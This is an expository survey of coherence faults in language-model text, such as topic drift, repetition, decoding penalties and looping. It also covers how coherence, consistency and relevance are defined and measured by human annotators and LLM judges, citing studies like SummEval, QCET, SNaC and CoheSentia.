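Scarecrow's Off-Prompt label covers several of these faults. In one example from Dou and colleagues, the prompt is "Dogs are the new kids". The continuation begins with dog owners, then mentions how rarely people visit the dentist, and returns to dogs. In another, the prompt reports record economic growth in China, and the continuation says the economy shrank by 10 percent. That continuation is on topic but contradicts the prompt. An Off-Prompt rate therefore includes contradictions as well as irrelevant text.

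### Hard cases

**Digressions.** A digression leaves the main question and comes back to it, whereas drift doesn't come back. Giora's condition that a writer should mark the departure helps readers tell the two apart early, since they expect a return after a phrase like "by the way". A marked departure is still drift if the text never returns, as when an article on the bakery says "A word about beetles" and then discusses beetles to the end.

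A detail that seems irrelevant when it appears may matter later. For example, a story may mention in its first paragraph that Ada is allergic to bee stings, which matters only when someone leaves a window open on the last page. To test such a sentence, an annotator can delete it and read on. If something later becomes harder to understand, the sentence was relevant. CoheSentia's raters couldn't apply this test because they judged each sentence before seeing the next.

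The deletion test is too strict for fiction if it measures only whether readers understand the plot. A description of rain on a tin roof may have no bearing on later events but still establish a mood. The same description would be irrelevant in a report on roofing costs. BooookScore's label for salience errors avoids this problem because it applies to plot summaries, which have a narrower purpose than novels, so readers can judge each detail by what it adds to the plot.

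A sentence can fit a story but not its title. Suppose a story called "The Last Ferry" is about two brothers who divide their dead mother's furniture. "Peter took the clock" fits the story but has nothing to do with a ferry. CoheSentia has separate reasons for irrelevance to the title and irrelevance to the earlier story, so a rater can record this. If the brothers miss the last ferry on the final page, there is no fault. But if the ferry never appears, every sentence is irrelevant to the title in the same way, and marking them all would count one fault many times. It makes more sense to say once that the story doesn't suit its title. The title was the prompt in CoheSentia, so this would also be a failure to follow the prompt.

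A prompt may also contain more than one demand. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories and asked two people to read some of them. One prompt was for a story, told close to the main character's inner monologue, about a hacker on a first date who can't stop noticing weaknesses in systems and people. One reader complained of "major drift from the prompt" because the story gave the character's inner life but little of the date. The other reader did not, and both gave the story the same overall score. The story met one demand at the expense of the other, which is different from losing the subject.

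### How often GPT-3 and GPT-4 left the subject

In CoheSentia's GPT-3 stories, relevance errors were less common than cohesion errors, which made up the majority. Maimon and Tsarfaty found that a story with one cohesion error often had more, while a story with one irrelevant sentence was less likely to have others. They take this to mean that GPT-3 usually kept to the story even after an unrelated sentence. But stories of six or seven sentences are too short for much gradual drift, so the result is mainly about stray sentences.

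Scarecrow reports less favorable results for models from the same period. Off-Prompt errors covered less of the text in larger models up to a point, but GPT-3 showed no further improvement, although it was more than 100 times the size of the large GPT-2. Dou and colleagues repeatedly sampled 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each read by ten workers, and counted an average of 167 Off-Prompt marks and 115 redundancy marks per sample. That is about one Off-Prompt mark for every three readings of a paragraph.

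Some of these marks may be mistaken. Off-Prompt was also the most common error workers marked in the journalists' own paragraphs, though at a lower rate, and Dou and colleagues suspect many false alarms. It is also unclear how GPT-3 should have continued some prompts. One opening sentence was a question about whether readers would rather be outdoors than stuck inside with ringing phones. GPT-3 continued with more questions, such as whether they could leave work at work. The continuation isn't strictly off the prompt, but it reads like a questionnaire instead of the article the prompt came from.

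In GPT-4's book summaries from 2023, Chang and colleagues found these errors per 100 sentences:

| Error | Incremental updating | Hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Duplication | 2.12 | 1.18 |

The salience rates amount to about 54 irrelevant details per 100 summaries with incremental updating and 29 per 100 with hierarchical merging. Both are small shares of all errors, since omissions were far more common. A model that has to fit a novel into a page or two is evidently more likely to omit something readers need than to include something they don't. The figures are weak evidence about essays or reports, where a model often has more space than it has material to fill.

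### Is repetition a coherence error?

SNaC classifies repetition as a language error, BooookScore counts it as a coherence error, and CoheSentia has no category for it. A repeated sentence stays on topic but gives readers nothing new, so it breaks the maxims of quantity and manner. It also breaks Reinhart's third condition, but only if "relevant" means "worth saying at this point" as well as "on topic".

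The broader meaning is more defensible, because repetition can confuse readers as well as bore them. One GPT-4 summary says that Proctor, who deals with problems at a school, seeks help to pay for a new roof. Later it says that his life "continues" as he deals with school issues such as funding a roof. The proofreader asked why the same information appeared twice. Readers who assume that every sentence has a purpose may conclude that a second roof needs replacing, or that the first attempt to raise money failed. Repeating an event can therefore make it look like two events, while repeating a lasting fact, such as the size of the school, is only tedious.

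Repetition within a text is different from similarity between texts. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with human stories and found that the models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did.

### Repetition that helps the reader

Writers have to repeat some words to keep referring to the same things. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) treats this reuse as part of how language is organized, and finds that models reuse sequences over long stretches differently from people. The study measures a statistical pattern, so it doesn't show which repetitions harm either kind of text.

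Repetition is useful when it gives readers something that the first mention no longer provides. A novelist can remind readers on page 300 that Ana is the notary's sister. A contract uses "the Tenant" fifty times because a synonym might seem to refer to someone else. A speaker repeats a phrase for emphasis, and the writer of a long argument may restate a claim before answering an objection. But readers don't need to be reminded of a fact they read two sentences earlier, because they still remember it.

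Programs usually measure repetition by counting word sequences, often as the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. These counts can't distinguish redundancy from harmless repetition. "The Bank of England raised rates and the Bank of England cut them" contains ten such sequences, one of which is a repeat, so it scores 10 percent although nothing is wrong with it. One of Scarecrow's examples of redundancy, "poor service or service that is bad", scores zero. To allow for harmless repeats, Rajendhran and colleagues didn't penalize their model for the first 8 percent of repeated four-word sequences across a story, though they did penalize repeats close together.

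When drift is measured by counting shared words, a text that stays on topic can still get a high drift score. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) divides the number of words that the beginning and end of a text share by the number that appear in either part, with a lower ratio meaning more drift. It reports drift above 0.88 for every generation method tested, in texts of little more than 100 tokens. But "Bees collect nectar from flowers" and "A hive can store honey all winter" share no words, so a short passage about beekeeping could get the maximum drift score. A text that repeated one sentence throughout would get the minimum.

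### How the choice of words affects both faults

A model gives each candidate token a score, and the program turns these scores into probabilities. If the temperature is 1, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ),

where ℓ is the score. Two common ways to choose a token from these probabilities are:

- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token.
- **Nucleus sampling**, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced in a paper published in 2020, first keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p. It then picks one of them at random, favoring the more probable ones.

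A frequency penalty changes the scores before either method is applied. For a token t, the new score is

ℓ(t) − α · c(t),

where c(t) is the number of times the model has already generated the token and α is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a story continues, "Nora had left her bag on the boat, so she walked back to the", and only three candidates exist for the next word. "Harbor" has already appeared twice, and α is 1.

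| Candidate | Score | Probability | Score with penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbor | 3 | 67% | 1 | 21% |
| village | 2 | 24% | 2 | 58% |
| station | 1 | 9% | 1 | 21% |

Without the penalty, greedy decoding selects "harbor". Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 drops "station", because the probabilities of the other two words already add up to 91 percent, and samples from "harbor" and "village". With the penalty, greedy decoding selects "village", which avoids a third "harbor" but sends Nora to the wrong place, since the boat is presumably in the harbor.

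Dou and colleagues tested 14 combinations of settings with GPT-3. Without the penalty, more random choices led to more Off-Prompt errors and fewer redundant passages. Greedy decoding, the least random method, was the worst setting of all, and workers marked more errors in its paragraphs than in those of the large GPT-2. With a penalty of 1, greedy decoding became the best setting, and its paragraphs had about as few marked errors as the journalists'.

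A likely explanation is that greedy decoding keeps GPT-3 on topic but makes it repeat itself, and the penalty removes much of the repetition. The tie with the journalists is misleading, however. One of the researchers checked a sample of the marks and estimated that 48 percent of those in GPT-3's paragraphs were real errors, compared with 9 percent in the journalists'. Redundancy was still more common in GPT-3's text.

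The penalty also works on tokens, not on meaning, so it can't prevent a model from making the same point in new words. GPT-3 already tended to do this, producing longer passages that repeated one idea, whereas the smallest GPT-2 wrote phrases like "starting to start". Dou and colleagues give an example in which three sentences in a row repeat the advice to think about the task and not about how to be more productive.

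A frequency penalty that suits a paragraph may also be wrong for a long story, because it grows each time a word appears. With a penalty of 1, a word that has appeared eight times loses eight points from its score, which divides its odds against an unused word by about 3,000. Ordinary words such as "the" can reach that count within a page, and a main character's name within a chapter. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however many times a token has appeared. Rajendhran and colleagues used a presence penalty of 1.5 for two Qwen3.5 models in their 2026 tests, so such settings are still in use for smaller models.

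### Why a model gets stuck

Penalties reduce repetition without addressing its cause. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They tested the models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it contained the same long sequence (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

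With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4 percent. If the small model had learned perfectly, it would have looped no more than its teacher, so imperfect learning must be part of the cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51 percent of responses to the hardest and 13 percent of responses to the easiest.

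Pipis and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple calculation. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and returns to an earlier step 30 percent of the time. The student has learned these proportions but can't distinguish the correct next step from four others, so it divides the 70 percent equally among the five, giving each 14 percent. Going back is then the most probable single choice, and greedy decoding always selects it. Small models they trained on an artificial path-finding task did loop under these conditions.

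Once a loop begins, each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to another. A higher temperature helps the model escape the loop, but the small models' responses were still longer than their teacher models' even without loops, so the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

The same mechanism might explain repetition in essays and stories. The right next point depends on the direction of the whole text, but restating the last point is nearly always plausible. Pipis and colleagues didn't test this, and they found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions. They credit larger models and better training data for the general decline in looping before reasoning models appeared.

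### Drift and repetition in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with random noise and refine a whole passage in repeated steps, rather than writing one token after another. *RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such models write more than the 1,024 tokens they were trained to produce. The outcome depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model uses other tokens to work out each one. Full attention uses the entire passage, including tokens farther apart than any the model met in training. Sliding-window attention uses only nearby tokens, so the model loses access to distant parts of the text.

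Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with three texts of about 2,000 tokens by the model ELF-B. With full attention, the model repeated generic advice about blogging. With a sliding window, it began with sports and ended with central banking. With their own method, RangeSWA, it kept to its subject, software called Webtop. RangeSWA adds summaries of distant passages and retrieves some of the passages themselves.

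This suggests a neat rule that too much distant context causes repetition and too little causes drift. The measurements don't support it as a general rule. The table gives the percentage of repeated four-word sequences:

| Model and length | Full attention | Sliding window | RangeSWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-B, 2,000 tokens | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| ELF-B, 8,000 tokens | 42.6 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| ELF-M, 4,000 tokens | 0.1 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
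| ELF-M, 8,000 tokens | 95.1 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| LangFlow, 2,000 tokens | 0.2 | 49.5 | 5.3 |

Full attention led to heavy repetition in both ELF models at 8,000 tokens. But at 4,000 tokens ELF-M hardly repeated itself with full attention, and in LangFlow, a different model, the sliding window caused the repetition.

Low perplexity doesn't always mean the text is good. ELF-M's perplexity with full attention was 22 at the length it was trained for and 218 at 4,000 tokens, where its text had become very hard to predict and was probably garbled. At 8,000 tokens the text was the worst of the three, yet its perplexity was only 4, because it repeated itself and repetition is easy to predict.

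Guo and colleagues measured drift by comparing the vocabulary of the first 60 words of a text with that of a later 60-word segment. For ELF-B at 2,000 tokens, similarity was 0.144 with RangeSWA and 0.065 when they switched off the retrieval of distant passages, compared with under 0.02 for segments from unrelated texts. Access to earlier passages therefore seems to help the model keep to its subject. Even so, an LLM judge gave RangeSWA's 8,000-token texts only 2.0 to 2.5 out of 5 for coherence. These are small experimental models, and the results don't carry over to chatbots that write token by token.

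### Longer stories by newer models

Leading models of 2026 rarely repeat themselves in loops as GPT-2 did, but their stories still get worse as they get longer. Rajendhran and colleagues gave a range of models 180 prompts, each with a target length between 1,000 and 12,000 words, and had GPT-5.4 score the results. Stories gained points for plot, character and style and lost points for structural drift, coherence problems and other faults. The highest possible score was 108.

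| Writer | 1,000–4,000 words | 4,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.1 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.7 | 57.1 |

Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 17 and 14 points between the shortest and longest targets, while scores for the human stories rose slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores seem to have held steady, but it wrote only 57 percent of the requested length for the longest targets, so its stories were much shorter than the others. GPT-5.4 may have scored its own stories too generously, though this wouldn't explain why their scores fell with length.

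These scores measure overall quality, so the decline could come from weaker plots or characters as well as from drift. They also don't measure how often errors occur or how many sentences a reader would cut.

The failure is much plainer in LongWriter-Zero-32B, an open model trained to write at length. When a prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, it wrote three and a half times as much on average, and Rajendhran and colleagues describe its stories as heavily repetitive. The model still did fairly well on ConStory-Bench, with a better average rank than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That ranking rewards length and has no category for repetition. Repetition makes a story longer without necessarily adding a contradiction, so it may have helped the model's rank.

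## What coherence, consistency and relevance mean as evaluation scores

Researchers who compare language models often ask people or an LLM judge to score each text for qualities such as coherence, consistency and relevance, rather than counting contradictions or marking where the text drifts. Reinhart uses the same terms, but the scores often measure something else.

### The SummEval scheme

One widely used set of definitions comes from SummEval, a 2021 collection of human ratings of machine-written news summaries. Sixteen systems summarized the same 100 articles, and five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. One of these was fluency, the quality of individual sentences, as here. The other three differ from Reinhart's terms:

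| Word | Reinhart | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The text meets all three conditions: cohesion, consistency and relevance | The text is well organized and its sentences build on one another |
| Consistency | All the sentences can be true together | Every statement follows from the source article |
| Relevance | Each sentence bears on the topic and the context | The summary selects the important content of the source |

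Reinhart's definition of coherence includes consistency and relevance. In SummEval, coherence is one of four separate scores, so a well-organized summary full of false claims could get 5 for coherence and 1 for consistency.

SummEval defines consistency as faithfulness to the source article. The article has to support every statement in the summary, so even a true fact counts against the summary if the model added it from general knowledge.

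Relevance in SummEval concerns which content a summary includes. A summary may stay on topic throughout and still rate poorly because it reports only minor details of the article. Raters also had to penalize redundancy, so repetition lowers a SummEval relevance score, although it has no clear place in Reinhart's account.

### One article and two summaries

Suppose a newspaper prints this article, in which the last sentence is left over from an earlier draft:

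> The council closed the Mill Street bridge on Monday because two of its supports had cracked. Buses will use Station Road until the bridge reopens in six weeks. The bridge will stay closed for six months.

Two systems summarize it:

- **Summary A:** The council has closed the Mill Street bridge for repainting, although its supports are sound. Buses will use Station Road until it reopens.
- **Summary B:** The council has closed the Mill Street bridge because two supports cracked. It will reopen in six weeks. It will stay closed for six months.

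Summary A contradicts the article but not itself. Summary B contradicts itself, but each of its sentences comes from the article. Under the two sets of definitions, they would probably fare like this:

| Criterion | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Reinhart | Met | Not met |
| Consistency, SummEval | Low | High |
| Relevance, Reinhart | Met | Met |
| Relevance, SummEval | Lower, because the real reason for the closure is missing | High |
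| Coherence, Reinhart | Coherent | Incoherent |
| Coherence, SummEval | High | Debatable |

The last entry is debatable because SummEval's definition concerns organization. Summary B is in a sensible order, but a rater who is confused by the two dates may feel that its sentences don't build on one another.

Summary B could get a high score for consistency only because the article contradicted itself. If an article's claims can all be true together, so can everything that follows from them. A summary of such an article can therefore contradict itself only if it adds or changes something, and SummEval counts that against consistency too. You couldn't tell from the score alone whether the summary had contradicted itself or only the article. A story written from a one-line prompt has no source article, so SummEval's definition of consistency doesn't apply to it, but Reinhart's does.

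Conflicting sources are common when a model summarizes several documents. Kampen, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) call SummEval's four criteria "widely established". In *LLM for Comparative Narrative Analysis*, they had 20 people use these criteria to rate summaries of paired political news stories. One task was to describe where the two stories disagreed. A model that stated both versions as fact would make the same mistake as Summary B.

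### Eight meanings of "coherence"

Researchers had used these words loosely long before SummEval. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) studied 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people evaluated generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality, and used 204 names for these qualities. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations that seemed to measure the same thing and found 71 distinct criteria.

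One name could also stand for several criteria. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, "readability" had ten and "coherence" had eight. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, quote some of the definitions of coherence. In one paper it meant that a poem was "thematically structured", and in another that a reply was comprehensible and relevant to the user's request. In a third it meant a conversation's "grammaticality and fluency", which researchers such as Maimon and Tsarfaty tried to keep out of their coherence scores.

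The figure of 71 is approximate because the papers often left out information needed to identify the criterion. They gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and for 311 they didn't report the question that raters answered. When nine of the researchers independently classified the same papers, Krippendorff's alpha for the choice of criterion was only 0.12, and it was 0.25 among the five who agreed best. The researchers revised their instructions again before the final count. The finding that definitions were often missing is more reliable than the exact number of criteria, and it explains why the researchers had so much trouble agreeing.

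### Where QCET places coherence

Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, built on this work to produce a standard list of 111 criteria. QCET sorts them first by what a rater or program compares the text with:

- nothing but the text itself;
- the input, such as a prompt or an article to summarize;
- target outputs, such as a summary that a person wrote for the same article;
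- something else outside the system, such as how quickly users finish a task with its help.

Criteria can also be divided by the kind of quality they assess. Correctness criteria are based on countable errors, so a text with no spelling errors has perfect spelling. Goodness criteria have no such maximum, and a text with no awkward phrases could still be made more fluent. Feature criteria cover properties such as formality, which are desirable in some texts and not in others.

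These are the criteria closest to Reinhart's and SummEval's:

| QCET criterion | Compared with | Kind | A better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Nothing else | Goodness | has content that hangs together better |
| Wellorderedness | Nothing else | Goodness | presents its content in a better order |
| Cohesiveness | Nothing else | Goodness | links its content better |
| Internal Consistency | Nothing else | Goodness | has more consistent content |
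| Consistency with Input | Input | Correctness | has fewer inconsistencies with the input |
| Absence of Additions | Input | Correctness | adds less that the input doesn't contain |
| Relevance to Input | Input | Goodness | is more relevant to the input |

QCET treats wellorderedness and cohesiveness as subtypes of coherence, each necessary but not sufficient for it. This is close to Reinhart's view of cohesion. QCET lists internal consistency separately, alongside coherence, so a rater could call a text coherent in QCET's sense even if it contradicts itself. QCET has no criterion called relevance among those that concern the text alone, so if a story with no source wanders off its own subject, a rater would have to count that against its coherence.

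Some of QCET's classifications are odd. It treats consistency with the input as a matter of correctness but internal consistency as a matter of goodness, although an annotator can count contradictions in either case. It also assigns coherence to content alone, whereas Belz and colleagues classified it in 2020 as a property of form and content together. QCET is meant to describe what researchers measure, not to prescribe what they should, so it reproduces some of the untidiness in their practice.

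Belz and colleagues classify an existing evaluation by the question its raters answered, even if that question doesn't match the criterion's name. One study reported scores for "naturalness", but its raters had judged whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, so QCET classifies the criterion as native speaker likeness. By the same method, SummEval's consistency combines Consistency with Input and Absence of Additions, and its relevance combines Relevance to Input with Nonredundancy, another criterion that concerns the text alone.

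### What researchers report now

Two surveys from 2026 show how much of this information papers now provide. In the first, *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts, and checked each paper for 20 items that another team would need to understand or repeat the evaluation.

Almost all the papers (98 percent) named the qualities they measured, but only about half included the guidelines for annotators, and about half justified their choice of qualities. The median paper reported seven of the 20 items. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so the true gaps are probably larger. In Howcroft and colleagues' older sample, about a fifth of the evaluations didn't name the quality they measured. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but papers seem to have improved more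 at naming qualities than at defining them.

The same survey suggests that human evaluation is becoming less common for long texts. Its counts imply that 61 percent of the papers on long-form generation used human evaluation in 2023, and 43 percent in 2025. Language models classified the papers, and people who checked a sample of those that passed the filter rejected about a fifth.

LLM judges have become common. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,334 text generation papers from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to extract information from them. Before 2023, fewer than 1 percent of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46 percent used one and 43 percent used human evaluation.

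Only 16 percent of all the 2025 papers, or about a third of those that used a judge, checked the judge's ratings against people's. Over the whole period, 433 papers used both a judge and human raters, but 179 of them didn't compare the two. Most of those 179 could have, because the judge and the people had rated at least one quality in common.

Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, after controlling for year, task and conference. LLM judges therefore don't seem to be directly replacing human evaluators.

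Older automatic measures have a similar problem with definitions. BLEU and ROUGE, for instance, count the words or word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. Two annotators searched a sample of 50 papers for statements of which quality each automatic measure was supposed to capture, and found one for only 21 to 36 percent of the measures mentioned. A ROUGE score reported beside a claim about coherence may therefore have little to do with coherence.

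### Do LLM judges keep the criteria apart?

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether LLM judges follow the definitions of the qualities they score. They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities were more correlated with each other than people's scores were. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched people's scores for a different quality better than people's scores for the same quality.

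The researchers started with 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and had GPT-4 damage each one in 18 ways. Each kind of damage targeted a particular quality. Inserting unsuitable connectives or swapping sentences, for example, was meant to harm coherence. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria. A good judge would lower only the scores for the qualities that the damage affected. Forty human annotators checked a sample to confirm which qualities each kind of damage should affect.

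The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell. "Non-contradiction" means that the text doesn't conflict with its source.

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Unsuitable connectives | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Swapped sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |

Changes meant to make the summaries less coherent hardly affected the coherence score, while spelling mistakes and conflicts with the source reduced it sharply. In one factual conflict, the original summary says that a man called Brian considers other tablets better than Apple's, and the damaged version says he thinks Apple's are best. The damaged version still reads well on its own. A judge like this would probably give Summary A a low coherence score because of its false claim about the bridge.

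Hu and colleagues also varied the definitions. For each term, they wrote a standard definition, a simplified one, a detailed one, one that only repeated the term ("whether the target is fluent") and one that described what each score from 1 to 5 meant. GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed. With detailed definitions, they were somewhat more sensitive to the damage they were supposed to reflect, but damage that should not have affected them still did. The scores apparently depended mostly on the meaning GPT-3.5 already associated with the term, whereas the human annotators' judgments changed with the definition.

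Other remedies brought varying improvements, none of them consistently significant. The researchers told the judge to consider only the given criterion, had it list the relevant problems before scoring, and had it check and revise its own evaluation.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage, but worse at ignoring grammatical errors and factual conflicts when they were irrelevant. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst at both. A more capable judge may therefore find more faults but still count them against the wrong criterion.

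These judges are several generations old, so the figures don't apply to the judges of 2026. Yang and colleagues' survey, which includes papers up to 2025, offers some indirect evidence on later ones. In 70 papers that human annotators examined, LLM judges matched people moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlations for coherence and fluency were around 0.4 or lower. We would expect this if judges still confused the criteria, but there are other possible explanations. People may have disagreed among themselves. The researchers also grouped the criteria by name without looking at the definitions, and "coherence" has meant many things, so its figure probably combines several different qualities.

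### Scores or named errors

Broad scores are popular because they are quick to collect and easy to average over thousands of texts. A rater can read a text once and give one number for each quality, whereas in Scarecrow, ten workers marked and explained the errors in every paragraph. A score can also reflect faults that have no exact location, such as drift, and merits that no list of errors covers. QCET's distinction between correctness and goodness supports this, since a text can be free of errors and still be less coherent than another.

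Scores can be compared within SummEval because the same raters used the same definitions for every system. Across papers, two coherence scores are comparable only if the raters answered similar questions. Readers often can't check this because the papers don't include the guidelines given to raters.

Raters may also interpret the same definitions differently. In SummEval, the average scores from crowd workers and experts were almost uncorrelated. One summary describes an incident caught on "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency with the article, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The crowd workers noticed that something was wrong but apparently lowered every score because of it, much as GPT-3.5 did.

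A named error is easier to check than a coherence score. If an annotator marks "six weeks" and "six months" in Summary B as a contradiction, anyone can compare the two phrases and judge whether they conflict. A researcher who prefers another label can still use the marks. The marks also show what needs repair, whereas a coherence score of 3 might reflect an unexplained character, a missing cause or a poor order of events.

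A broad score may be enough to choose between two systems if the researchers publish the question they asked and test any LLM judge on that particular quality. It can't show which errors a model makes or how often. Researchers can also collect both scores and error labels, as Maimon and Tsarfaty did for CoheSentia, to see which errors go with low scores.

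## How well people and programs find coherence errors

A list of named errors is useful only if annotators who apply it mark the same errors. If they disagree, there is no settled answer to compare a program's output with. Agreement doesn't prove them right, though, since they may all overlook the same error.

### Rating a whole text or one passage at a time

*SNaC* first used the usual method, having three experienced crowd workers rate each of 100 book summaries for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.19, compared with 0.48 for crowd workers who rated much shorter news summaries for SummEval. A summary of more than 500 words can have many faults, and each rater has to decide how much each one should count.

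Agreement was much higher when annotators marked errors in a few sentences at a time. The table gives alpha for a yes-or-no question, whether the text contained any coherence error:

| Unit | Researchers | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Segment of two to four sentences | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Agreement is probably higher for segments because two people who notice the same problem may mark it in neighboring sentences.

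The rise from 0.19 to 0.69 has several causes. People agree more easily on a yes-or-no question than on a five-point scale, and a segment is easier to judge than a long summary. To allow for these differences, the researchers converted SummEval's ratings of news summaries, which are about as long as a segment, into yes-or-no answers. Alpha for these was 0.49, so agreement was still higher with SNaC's method. Training may explain part of the remaining difference, because SNaC's workers had passed a test on two summaries, received individual feedback and studied a complete set of the researchers' own marks.

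CoheSentia offers a better comparison because Maimon and Tsarfaty used both methods on the same stories, with raters trained in both. In the holistic method, a rater read the whole story and scored it from 0 to 100. In the incremental method, the rater judged each sentence and then scored the story. Agreement between raters on the final score, measured by alpha, was 0.66 with the holistic method and 0.86 with the incremental method.

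Maimon and Tsarfaty conclude that careful attention to each sentence makes raters agree more. Another possible reason for the agreement is that raters base a story's score on the number of errors they have just marked. The number of complaints about a story correlated with its score at −0.89, which fits this explanation. Weak stories tended to get higher scores under the incremental method than under the holistic one, perhaps because the raters had tried harder to make sense of every sentence.

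### Agreement by type of error

Agreement in SNaC differs greatly between types of error, which the overall figures don't show. This table gives alpha for the exact words that annotators marked. The last column gives the share of words marked by at least one crowd worker that a second worker also marked.

| Error | Researchers | Crowd workers | Marked by a second worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New character without introduction | 0.91 | 0.69 | 67% |
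| Abrupt scene transition | 0.57 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Missing reference to an event or object | 0.25 | 0.10 | 11% |
| Inconsistency | 0.18 | 0.13 | 14% |

An unfamiliar name is easy to spot, but a reader must remember the earlier statement to notice a contradiction. The researchers also compared one worker's marks with the combined marks of two others. The single worker found 71 percent of the unintroduced characters that the other two marked, but only 36 percent of the abrupt transitions and 17 percent of the missing references.

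Most of the single worker's marks for missing references had no match either. They could be false alarms or real errors that the other two had missed, and agreement figures don't show which. After looking at the marks, the researchers concluded that workers were usually right about what they marked but overlooked a lot, so they kept every mark from all three.

Scarecrow's annotators agreed even less. SNaC recalculated their agreement for three randomly chosen workers per paragraph, and alpha averaged 0.14 across the ten error types and 0.05 across the five with the lowest agreement.

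In CoheSentia, raters chose from a list of reasons for each incoherent sentence. Alpha was 0.88 for cohesion, 0.86 for consistency and 0.76 for relevance, but lower for every individual reason:

| Reason | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Sentence doesn't make sense | 0.83 |
| Unintroduced entity | 0.66 |
| Relation to earlier sentences doesn't make sense | 0.60 |
| Conflict with earlier information | 0.80 |
| Conflict with world knowledge | 0.73 |
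| Irrelevant to the title | 0.63 |
| Irrelevant to the earlier story | 0.62 |

Raters could therefore agree that a sentence had a cohesion problem but disagree about which problem it was. We would expect this when the reasons overlap, as they did for the angry man in "The Unforgiving Road". Raters agreed very well (0.90) on which sentence in a story was the first incoherent one.

The two studies give similar figures for unintroduced people and things, but not for contradictions, which are probably easier to notice in CoheSentia's much shorter stories.

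### Which errors lower the overall score

Both studies also compared the number of errors annotators marked in a text with the overall score they gave it. A negative correlation means that texts with more errors tended to score lower.

| Study | Type of error | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| CoheSentia | All | −0.89 |
| CoheSentia | Cohesion | −0.81 |
| CoheSentia | Consistency | −0.63 |
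| CoheSentia | Relevance | −0.44 |
| SNaC | All | −0.33 |
| SNaC | Coherence errors | −0.26 |
| SNaC | Language errors | −0.34 |

SNaC concludes that workers gave more weight to grammar and other language errors than to coherence errors, even when rating coherence. The evidence for this is thin. A gap of 0.08 could easily arise by chance in a sample of 100 summaries, and the error type with the strongest correlation, the missing reference (−0.29), is a coherence error. CoheSentia can't settle the question because Maimon and Tsarfaty corrected the grammar before anyone rated the stories.

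A correlation depends partly on how common an error is, so CoheSentia's figures don't necessarily rank errors by how much each one bothers readers. Suppose a rater starts every story at 10 points and subtracts one point for each cohesion error and two for each irrelevant sentence. Ten stories have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 cohesion errors, and one of the stories with two cohesion errors also has an irrelevant sentence. The correlation with the score is then −0.92 for cohesion errors and −0.39 for irrelevant sentences, although an irrelevant sentence lowers the score by twice as much.

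Something like this seems to have happened in CoheSentia. Maimon and Tsarfaty report that one irrelevant sentence lowered the score more than one cohesion error did, the reverse of the order in the table. Calculated from their published counts, the average score on a scale from 1 to 5 was about 3.7 for stories with exactly one cohesion error, 3.3 for stories with one consistency error and 3.0 for stories with one irrelevant sentence.

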